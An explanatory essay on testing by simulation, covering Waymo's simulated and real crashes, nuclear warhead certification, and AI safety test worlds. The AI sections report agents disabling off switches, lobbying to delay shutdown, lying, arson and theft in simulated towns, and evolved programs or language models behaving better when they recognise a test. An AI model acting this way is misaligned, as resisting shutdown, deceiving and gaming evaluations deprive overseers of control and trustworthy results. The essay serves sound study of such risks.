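The perfect score in the first row mostly required ordinary careful driving, such as stopping at red lights and staying in lane. Responding to someone else's mistake is a better test of skill, although the Waymo needed no hard braking or swerving in 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided that way. In the four less severe crashes, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path at the last moment. The estimated chance of a serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best of these cases, but only from 48% to 37% in the worst. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

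These results make the software look better than it is, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. Another human driver in the same situations would also have avoided many of them, since some of the original drivers were probably drunk, tired or distracted. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with an attentive driver would help.

The sample also can't contain the kinds of crash that only a computer would cause. It includes no freeway crashes, and every crash with recorded road conditions happened on a dry road. By the rule of three, 52 successes out of 52 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

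### Altering a recorded drive

Recordings of ordinary drives are far more plentiful than recordings of fatal crashes, and a small change can make an ordinary drive dangerous. The simplest change is to remove a human intervention. According to a Verge article reposted as *Waymo autonomous vehicle simulation car crash deaths*, Waymo did this with data from 6.1 million miles of driving. Engineers simulated what the software would have done if safety drivers had not taken control to prevent a crash. This shows whether the driver prevented a crash or just took over early.

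Recorded traffic can't react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind it will carry on and hit it. To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how that driver would have responded. The further the simulated drive departs from the recording, the more the result depends on that model.

Images have the same problem. A new route might bring into view the area behind a parked lorry, where the original cameras recorded nothing. Methods that rebuild a scene only from recorded views fail there. A learned world model can fill the gap with something plausible, but it may not match what was there.

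### The Waymo World Model

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a version of Google DeepMind's Genie 3 adapted for driving. It can alter recorded scenes or generate new ones. Because Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and Waymo's cars use it to locate objects.

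Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can change what the car does and see what follows, for example whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the roads and traffic signals, add other road users and decide how those behave.
- **Text.** They can ask for a different time of day or kind of weather, or describe a whole new scene.

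The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place. A more efficient version can simulate longer scenes. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a drive out of a fire, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

The announcement included no benchmark results, such as how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar or how often the driving software fails in generated scenes. The most useful figure would be how similarly the software drives in a real scene and in a generated copy of it. Waymo could measure that on thousands of ordinary drives, and may already have done so.

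Waymo cannot make such a comparison for a tornado that none of its cars has driven near. Lidar is a particular worry, because online video shows what a flood looks like but not how laser pulses reflect off moving water. The model had to learn about lidar from Waymo's own data, which probably includes few floods.

A generated scene also comes without a probability, so driving into the elephant would reveal a fault but not a crash rate.

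### What failed on the road in 2026

Two months after Waymo presented its simulated flood, a real flood led to a recall. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the event. On April 20 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

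The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo immediately restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely, but it was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the notice in May.

The freeway problems were more persistent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the notice, the software had failed to recognise the zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo had installed new software on every driverless car by June 29.

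The new software did not solve the problem. Between October 1 and November 6, eight more cars failed to recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Waymo's later filings, cited in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its operating limits on November 6, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes the decision to two incidents. Three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway service in other states too. It filed two more recalls on November 19,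 and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had not yet finished the fix for closed lanes.

The other November recall followed a crash in May. A car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when they had cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had detected the instruction to stop but did not keep applying it once the officer was out of sight.

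### What the failures reveal about simulation

Waymo hasn't published a list of the scenes it simulated before these events. Its testers may never have built similar scenes, or the software may have passed them because the simulation was wrong or the test measured the wrong thing. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

The recall notices do allow some guesses. In the flood, the car had already detected the water, so more realistic images of water would probably not have exposed the fault. To expose it, a test would have had to count slowing down but still driving into the water as a failure. If collisions were the only failures counted, the car might have passed.

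On the freeway, the car sometimes had to weigh a construction zone against another hazard. Tests that present one hazard at a time would miss that conflict. The crash at the junction required the officer to give an instruction and then disappear from view before the road ahead cleared. A tester would have to think of that sequence or use a search that could find it.

Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles, yet a fault involving roadworks still showed up 13 times in under six weeks. Most drivers meet roadworks far more often than tornadoes or elephants. A simulator that can show almost anything doesn't help much if testers simulate the wrong scenes.

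The autumn failures also suggest that Waymo tested its June fix on too narrow a range of closures. The same may be true of its fix for school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped buses with flashing red lights, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation came after the update.

But these events don't show that simulation is useless, because recall notices leave out any fault that engineers found in simulation and fixed before release. The notices also leave out how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

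### Fewer injuries all the same

Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,025.

Waymo also found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo's cars and 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance can strongly affect a count as small as three, so the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

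The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, got a similar result for injuries. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally tell the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for people, though on a small sample. The institute analyzed the crash reports itself but relied on mileage figures from Waymo.

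These results are compatible with California's ban, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still endanger road crews on freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so they would not have raised the injury rate even if freeways had been included.

The road record also provides a rough check on the Chandler simulations. In data through December 2025, Waymo's cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 expected from the human benchmark, a reduction of 96%. They had 57 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 102 expected, a reduction of 44%. The smaller reduction is consistent with the simulations four years earlier, in which the only crashes the software could do nothing about were those where another vehicle hit the car from behind.

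The match is imperfect because the road figures include crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead, most of the crashes were not fatal, and the software has changed a great deal since 2021. Still, the pattern appeared in simulation first and then on real roads, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a simulator.

### Certifying a weapon without exploding it

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992. Every year since the mid-1990s, weapons scientists have had to judge from other evidence whether each type of warhead would still work. The Energy Department and the Pentagon then report on the whole stockpile. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, endorsed their latest report that the arsenal was safe and reliable and saw no need for explosive tests, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

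The work begins with real warheads. Technicians take a few apart each year and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of ageing. The laboratories also run experiments on separate parts of the process:

- In a hydrodynamic test, they detonate the weapon's chemical explosive around a stand-in for the plutonium and take X-ray pictures as the metal collapses.
- In a subcritical experiment, they use real plutonium but keep it from starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.
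- At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams crush tiny capsules of fuel, briefly producing temperatures and pressures otherwise found only in stars and nuclear explosions.

A simulator combines these pieces. It starts with the condition of an aged warhead and calculates what happens from the first detonation to the final nuclear explosion. Scientists check it by simulating old tests and comparing the results with the measurements taken at the time.

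The decision then depends on how much room for error there is. A modern warhead has two stages, and the first must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin *M* is the energy the simulator predicts from the first stage minus the minimum needed. The uncertainty *U* covers the possible error in both numbers. Scientists want *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator predicts 10 units of energy, the second stage needs 7, and the uncertainty is 1.5. Then *M*/*U* = 3/1.5 = 2. If ageing reduces the prediction to 8.5, the ratio falls to 1, and the warhead might fail. The laboratories could increase the margin by replacing the warhead's tritium more often, since this gas boosts the first stage but decays over the years. They could also run experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

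*U* is the weak point because it includes only the errors that scientists know to look for. If the simulator leaves out a physical effect, the archive will reveal the omission only if the effect mattered in a past test. Scientists also tuned parts of the simulator to match old tests, so its agreement with those tests is weak evidence of its accuracy. Correctly predicting a test that nobody used for tuning is stronger evidence, but the number of such tests is limited. Most of the archived tests involved fairly new weapons, so they provide little direct evidence about plutonium that has aged for forty years.

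### The moratorium in late 2026

The United States appears to be keeping to its moratorium in practice, but its government no longer defends it. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, and already does so all the time without nuclear explosions, so it was unclear whether the order meant explosions.

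In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests to match alleged secret tests by China and Russia (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Both countries deny carrying out such tests. In March another State Department official told the Senate that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, in Newsmax's *State Dept*, 2026). Yeaw later defended preparations to resume explosive testing (Defense Daily, *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*). No American nuclear explosion seems to have followed.

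Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes how the U.S. government used conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear test muffled by a large underground cavity. The goal was to improve detection of such tests. This is another case where a partial experiment stands in for one that the country isn't carrying out.

The dispute over testing is partly about who would learn more. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviews experts who expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, which would let those countries catch up. Test counts support this concern, since ten more tests would add more than a fifth to China's archive of about 45 but less than 1% to the American one. Yeaw replies that rivals are already learning from small secret tests, so American restraint only leaves the United States behind. If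 he is right about the secret tests, his argument has some force, although a low-yield test would reveal much less about how a full-size weapon works.

### Frequent events and a fixed archive

A company with thousands of cars on the road can check its simulator every week by predicting how often the cars will brake hard or bump into something, then comparing the prediction with the following week's driving. Minor events are common enough to make this comparison useful. In 43% of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo reported through December 2025, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

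There is less evidence for more severe events, with hundreds of scrapes but about three serious crashes. A simulator that predicts scrapes well may still predict deaths poorly. Road data also goes out of date as streets, traffic and software change.

Nuclear test data stays useful much longer, because the physics of plutonium has not changed since 1962. But a warhead in storage has no scrapes or near misses to reveal errors in the simulator. When Waymo's software was wrong about closed lanes, its cars drove into them and the company found out within days. If the weapons simulator is wrong about how an old warhead's parts work together, the laboratories' separate experiments could all look normal, and the error could go unnoticed for decades.

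## Testing how AI agents behave in extreme situations

Researchers use toy universes to see how an AI agent would behave in extreme situations before it faces them in reality, such as gaining enough power to ignore everyone else, running short of something it needs, or working for weeks without supervision. Very small worlds can show whether a safety design works as its mathematics implies. Richer worlds full of language models have produced arson, lies and extinction, but the agents' instructions may explain part of this, and a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested.

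### Gridworlds with a hidden score

In 2017 DeepMind released nine small test worlds called gridworlds, each laid out in squares like a chessboard. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) explains that every world has two scores. The agent learns from a reward, which it might get for reaching a goal in few moves. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, also reflects whether it acted safely. If the reward is high and the performance score is low, the agent has learned something its designers didn't want.

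One world tests whether an agent will disable its own off switch. The short route to the goal passes through a pink square that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A purple button disables the pink square, but reaching it takes extra steps. Suppose the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The risk of interruption then lowers its average score by at least 25 points, so it would score higher by taking a ten-step detour to the button. The designers still want the agent to take the short route and risk being interrupted.

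Leike and colleagues tested two leading learning agents of the time with the same reward. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow DQN went straight to the goal. Even when the reward favours disabling the switch, therefore, a tester has to run a learning agent to find out whether it will do so.

Both agents failed in two other worlds. In one, they pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it, because a reversible route took more steps. In the other, they learned a path beside a pool of lava and generalised poorly when the lava moved by one row. The researchers weren't surprised, since nobody had designed these agents to avoid such mistakes. The results are weak evidence about today's models, but each world is small enough that anyone can see which move was wrong.

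### An agent with perfect foresight

A gridworld agent may misbehave just because it learned poorly. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) removes that possibility by giving an agent perfect foresight. The agent runs a copy of the simulator that runs its universe, so it knows the consequences of every action before choosing one. The world is so small that all the simulations shown in the paper together take less than two seconds on one processor core.

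The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. The people in this universe gradually turn against petrol cars and press a button to stop their production. After that, each petrol car loses the agent 2 points. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. But the agent can also build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

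Delaying the button press by one step gains the agent 10 points, because it earns 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Lobbying for one step lowers its score by only 2 points, so in Holtman's simulations the agent lobbies whenever it has any influence. If each lobbying effort delays the press by two steps, the agent can lobby in every second step and keep the button unpressed until the factory closes.

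Changing the reward can stop the agent from lobbying. If electric cars are worth 2 points after the button is pressed, the agent gains nothing by changing when that happens, so it doesn't lobby. At 2.5 points, it lobbies for an earlier press. The designers would have to find the exact balancing figure before starting the agent, because if people chose the figure when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby over it. Holtman's solution builds on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, in which the agent itself calculates the balancing figure when the button is pressed.

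Holtman developed this into a safety layer and proved that it makes an agent corrigible in a large class of universes without hostile forces. A corrigible agent doesn't resist when authorised people change its goals. Holtman developed the theory and the simulator together, and used the simulator to check the theory. The simulator also needed checking, because rounding errors in its first version made the button press come one step late in a few runs.

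A single bad result in a world like this can refute a general claim about a design, but a good result shows only that the design meets the stated requirements, which may be the wrong ones. Holtman later described an agent that provably met every requirement in the paper and was still less corrigible than people would ideally want.

The car factory simulation also assumes answers to the hardest questions. One number represents the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying and people's ability to resist it. The simulation shows what follows from each value, but not which value would apply to a real AI system and government. The proof covers agents that maximise a written reward function, and language models may not fit that description well.

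### Giving an agent power over its world

A much more ambitious test would raise agents in a simulated society and see how they treat others they no longer need. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes worlds where agents grow up, learn, and cooperate or compete to survive, until one of them wins decisive power. (LOVE stands for "learning other's values or empowerment".) The winner must then choose whether to give up its own life to revive all the other agents and empower them permanently, or sacrifice their lives to rule forever. The winner passes or fails on this choice, so winning power isn't itself a failure.

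The worlds would have a historical or fantasy setting, with magic in place of technology. A spell could stand in for a nuclear weapon, so agents could reach dangerous inventions without a long industrial history. Panels of people would score the agents' conduct, and a narrower AI would learn to predict those scores so the method could cover many more cases. Losing agents could also act as judges. Experimenters would copy them out of several worlds and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

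Cannell wants to test architectures, the general designs of minds, more than individual agents. The agents wouldn't know anyone was scoring them, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. After many runs with increasingly capable agents, researchers might be able to predict how altruistic a given design would be in the real world. Cannell expects this testing to add little to development costs, because developers do many exploratory training runs anyway. If those took place in simulated worlds, the only extra run would be a final one outside them.

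*Blog post review*, a response on the Bayesian Investor blog, finds the idea fairly promising but expects it to fail by default, either because the computation would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release their systems after too little testing. The reviewer mainly doubts whether anyone would have enough computing power to simulate a sufficiently realistic world. A small village might expose many kinds of psychopath, but only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world appeared to offer vast resources, the agent might try to use them, and the simulator couldn't handle that.

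A reader commenting on the review raises a more basic objection, that the test means little unless the other inhabitants are intelligent and humanlike. The reader doubts that anyone can build such agents without first copying human minds into computers.

Test results may also fail to transfer to the real world. Cannell argues that a mind's training environment shapes it more than its architecture does. If that's right, a design that proved altruistic in a magical kingdom might turn out quite differently in the final run, when it learns from real-world data. The reviewer adds that people combine real altruism with a desire to look altruistic, and agents raised like people may do the same. Observing a winner with no one left to impress would be a good way to tell the two motives apart, but only if the winner believed that nobody was watching.

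Cannell also raises the moral objection that the agents might have welfare of their own. A test of this kind would put them through conflict, defeat and death. Making them more like people would make the test more informative but also strengthen the objection. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, and storing every agent of moral worth so that someone can revive it later, though this wouldn't undo anything it had already suffered. Cannell roughly estimates that a human-sized mind would take up 10 terabytes, which cost about $100 a year to store in 2022. Cannell thinks simulators should make such low-cost concessions now, but must balance them against the danger of losing control to selfish AI.

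### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Simulating a society takes fewer resources with language models, because they have already learned how people talk, trade and vote. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) let ten language-model agents run a simulated town for 15 days in each of five parallel worlds. Four worlds used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. All five worlds had the same roles, rules, tools and starting conditions.

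Each agent in the town constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by convincing the others that its work deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. With 70% of the vote, they can pass laws or permanently remove an agent. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software allows all three.

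The table shows one run of each world. The offence counts come from Emergence AI's announcement *Emergence World*, and the figures for confirmed lies come from the paper.

| World | Offences | Agents alive at the end | Lies confirmed from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
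| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The counts are rough. The paper attributes only 237 offences to agents in the mixed world and gives two figures, 28 and 56, for the fires one agent set.

A low offence count can also mean that agents did very little. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no offences, but they cast no votes and failed to keep themselves alive. In the Claude world, which had no offences, agents told the most confirmed lies. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the records showed that it had credits. Lie counts are a poor way to compare the agents' honesty, because the Claude world stayed active far longer than the Grok world, and a lie told to five neighbours counted as five.

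Emergence AI's boldest conclusion is that agents that behaved safely with others of the same model learned unsafe behaviour from other models' agents in the mixed world. The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade, out of 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in that world. After a Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole Flora's credits twice.

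The episode shows that a model with a clean record may retaliate when provoked. The Claude-only world couldn't reveal this because it had no arsonist. But three acts of retaliation aren't much evidence that an agent gradually adopts its neighbours' standards.

Offences in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. But according to the company's announcement, offences levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which supports the simpler explanation that fewer agents were left to commit them.

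### One run and a leading prompt

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times but report figures for only one run, which they call representative. They say the overall pattern was the same each time, so the gap between 0 and 683 offences probably isn't due to chance. Smaller differences could easily be due to chance, because the ten agents in a world influence one another and one early fight can change the rest of the run.

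The study keeps everything but the model the same, which is a real strength, but it lacks a comparison with different instructions. Each agent has to maintain its "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to do so before adding that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One role requires the agent to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontation.

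A model could reasonably read all this as an invitation to play a villain. The offence counts therefore partly measure how each model responds to a prompt that both suggests and forbids an act. Running the same worlds without those lines would show how much they affect the counts.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the makers instead say the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit the Grok world, where the first punch came within hours and five agents had committed offences by the end of the first day.

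All six authors work for Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes as an enterprise AI start-up. The company argues from its results that future agents will need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software that provably blocks forbidden actions. It builds agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion and in the publicity, though the conclusion may be right. But it released the prompts and logs, so outsiders can check how far the instructions shaped the results. It also warns against using the results to rank models, partly because it tested cheaper versions rather than each company's best, but Angelo's headline called Claude the safest.

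### Scarcity and death in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), published in March by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses only one model but has much better controls. Twenty agents start on a 50 × 50 grid. They have to find food, and they die when they run out of energy or after 100 steps. They can reproduce, give energy to one another or take it by force. They can also leave written notes, which remain after they die for later agents to read and edit.

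The team ran eight versions of this world five times each, for a total of 40 runs. Most versions change one feature of the main version, in which food is scarce. The table gives averages for six versions. No run could last longer than 3,000 steps.

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No suggested aims, only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
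| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Memory of the past 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and the longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Notes that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

A small change in the instructions was enough to make the society die out. Agents told to be creative wrote many notes but neglected food and reproduction, and on average their populations lasted barely longer than a single lifespan. An operator who gave a real group of agents one appealing goal might see a similar result, although these agents ran on a fairly small model, and agents running on a better one might not have neglected food.

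Groups of agents fought more when food was plentiful, and the researchers conclude that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation. However, the agents with plentiful food also had a longer memory, so they should be compared with agents that had the same memory but scarce food. In that comparison, populations lasted an average of 419 steps with plentiful food and 755 with scarce food. This supports the conclusion only weakly, because each version was run five times.

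Agents who couldn't read the shared notes helped one another less and were more aggressive, but their populations lasted longest. The team suspects that having less to read made decisions easier. Because cooperation and survival didn't go together in this case, a test that measured only one could give a misleading picture of the other.

Aggression was rare, which the team attributes to developers training language models to be cooperative. But one agent posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to keep others away. Late in one run, agents wrote notes ordering everyone to report to a command post and threatening those who refused, as well as notes calling for freedom from orders.

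Such episodes are hard to interpret because the program gives each agent a personality, including random levels of honesty and dominance. The team included those traits partly to offset the model's tendency to cooperate. If an agent with a high dominance score claims territory, it may just be following its description.

A second language model labelled the behaviour in the logs, and the team compared its analysis with human assessments. Cognizant sells technology services, including AI systems, so it too has an interest in showing that groups of agents can organise themselves. It released the code and the data.

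### When a model recognises the test

A car's braking software responds to a simulated pedestrian as it would to a real one if the sensor data match, but a language model can also reason about where its data came from. If it concludes that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual in order to pass, or worse because its actions would harm nobody real. These effects add to the ordinary reasons why results in simulation differ from results in reality.

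Researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some mention this suspicion in their written reasoning. Agents in Emergence World had strong clues, because the prompt names the world and the language model that powers each agent's "brain". One agent, Mira, began posting messages on the town billboard to test whether they would influence the human operators. The results may therefore describe how these models act in a game with an audience.

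A simple calculation shows how badly recognition can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *m* when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction *q* of tests. The tester then measures a rate of

(1 − *q*) × *m*

If *m* is 2% and *q* is 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. A tester who knew *q* could correct for this, much as importance sampling corrects for dangers that a simulation makes too common. But counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a rough guide to *q*, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without changing its behavior.

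Agents can recognize a test most easily when the situation is extreme, which is the kind of situation these tests are meant to study. A routine request to fix a program looks the same in a test as in real work, but a message offering an agent control of a country looks like a test because people rarely send such messages for any other reason.

Cannell described a related problem, in which an agent that believes in judgement after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness reveals little about its values. He proposed raising agents in worlds without computers or religions that teach such judgement, so that the idea of a test would never occur to them. This isn't possible with a model trained on much of the internet, including discussions of how to test AI.

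Testers can make scenarios more convincing by starting from records of real work and changing one detail, as Waymo does with recorded drives. This should help with long unsupervised tasks, which companies already give to agents and can record. It helps much less with scenarios where an agent holds decisive power, because no agent has ever held it, so there is no recording to start from.

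## How simulated worlds mislead

A simulated world can give wrong answers even when no agent in it could recognise a test. Selection favours agents that exploit errors in the simulator, and a longer search turns up more of those errors. Errors too small to notice in one step can add up over many steps to far more than the risk of a rare accident. Learned simulators can be badly wrong outside their training data, and no simulator can produce an accident whose cause its programmers left out. Engineers can train robots in simulation to work well in reality, but the methods they use don't make a simulated failure rate correct.

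### Creatures that exploit errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolved programs that surprised the people running them. In several, the most successful programs exploited a fault in the simulated physics.

Some of Karl Sims's early swimming creatures sped through the water by twitching small parts of their bodies. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. For a mass bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

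1 + (ω*h*)²

where ω is how fast the mass oscillates, in radians per second, and *h* is the length of the step in seconds. If ω*h* is 0.01, the mass gains 1% in energy over 100 steps, which nobody would notice. If it oscillates ten times as fast, it gains 170%. Swimming is more complicated than a spring, but the creatures were getting free energy from the same kind of error, and fast twitching made the error larger.

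Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a body had fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulation less accurate. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out. These pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

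Such errors can be dangerous in engineering. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once, solutions appeared that scored nearly perfectly but were among the worst possible designs. They produced a force too large for the program to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

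Fixing one error in a simulation may expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution put all the atoms in the same place, which the physicists' energy model allowed. After they patched the model, evolution found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning also exploit simulators. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games, seekers began using a locked ramp to climb onto a box,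 which they then rode to the shelter.

This "box surfing" worked because an agent could push itself in any direction, even when it was off the ground, and could hold on to the box beneath it. A real person standing on a box has only the box to push against, so pushing forwards would push the box backwards. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* presents box surfing as an innovative use of tools. It was innovative within the rules of the simulation, but it would not move a real robot across the floor.

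Packt Hub lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### Why a stronger search makes this worse

The more variants a search tries, the more likely it is to find a bug in the simulator. If one variant in 100 million exploits a bug, a search through 10,000 variants has a 0.01% chance of finding it, while a search through a billion is almost certain to. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the first four stages of strategy took about 110 million games. Agents learned to ride boxes only later, so a team that stopped after the fourth stage would have had no reason to think they could.

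A stronger search inflates scores even without a dramatic bug. An agent's simulated score is its true performance plus some error, so the agent with the top score probably has a favourable error. Suppose true performance and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among 100 agents will have an average simulated score of 3.5, of which 1.8 is error. The top scorer among a million will average 6.9, of which 3.4 is error. The longer search finds a better agent, but that agent's score overstates its performance by nearly twice as much.

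This is a mild case because the error varies no more than the performance does. A bug that creates energy can keep raising a simulated swimmer's speed past the limit of any real body. If a search runs long enough, nearly all of the winners' score may come from the bug. Fast simulators that need little computing power make evolution practical, but they therefore also make it more likely to find their faults.

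Simulated organisms can also evolve to behave differently in a test than in the rest of their world. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying themselves in response.

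Ofria then varied the inputs. Programs evolved that did the tasks for faster copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line. These programs could not reason, whereas a language model that behaves differently in a test may have reasoned about its situation.

### How small errors add up

Even without selection, small errors can ruin an estimate of a rare risk. This is usually stated in terms of total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If a car's chance of skidding on the next step is 0.3% in the simulator and 0.31% in reality, the total variation between the simulated and real distributions is at least 0.01 percentage points, or 10⁻⁴.

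Suppose that from every possible state, the simulator's distribution for the next step is within *e* of the real one. Start the real and simulated worlds in the same state, and match their random outcomes as closely as the probabilities allow. As long as the two worlds are identical, they have at least a 1 − *e* chance of staying identical for another step. The chance that they have separated after *T* steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ. An event can happen in one world and not the other only if they have separated, so

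|P(event in simulation) − P(event in reality)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ ≤ *Te*

With *e* = 10⁻⁴ and *T* = 100, the possible error is 0.01. If the simulated risk of a crash is one in a million, the real risk could be anywhere from zero to about 1%, or 10,000 times the simulated risk. More runs would make the simulated figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the real one.

To guarantee an error below 10⁻⁷, a tenth of that one-in-a-million risk, the tester would need *e* to be no more than 10⁻⁹. Even if every mistake were obvious when it happened, by the rule of three the tester would have to check about 3 billion real steps, or 30 million runs, without finding one. Measuring the risk directly to within 10%, without the simulator, would take about 100 million real runs, only about three times as many.

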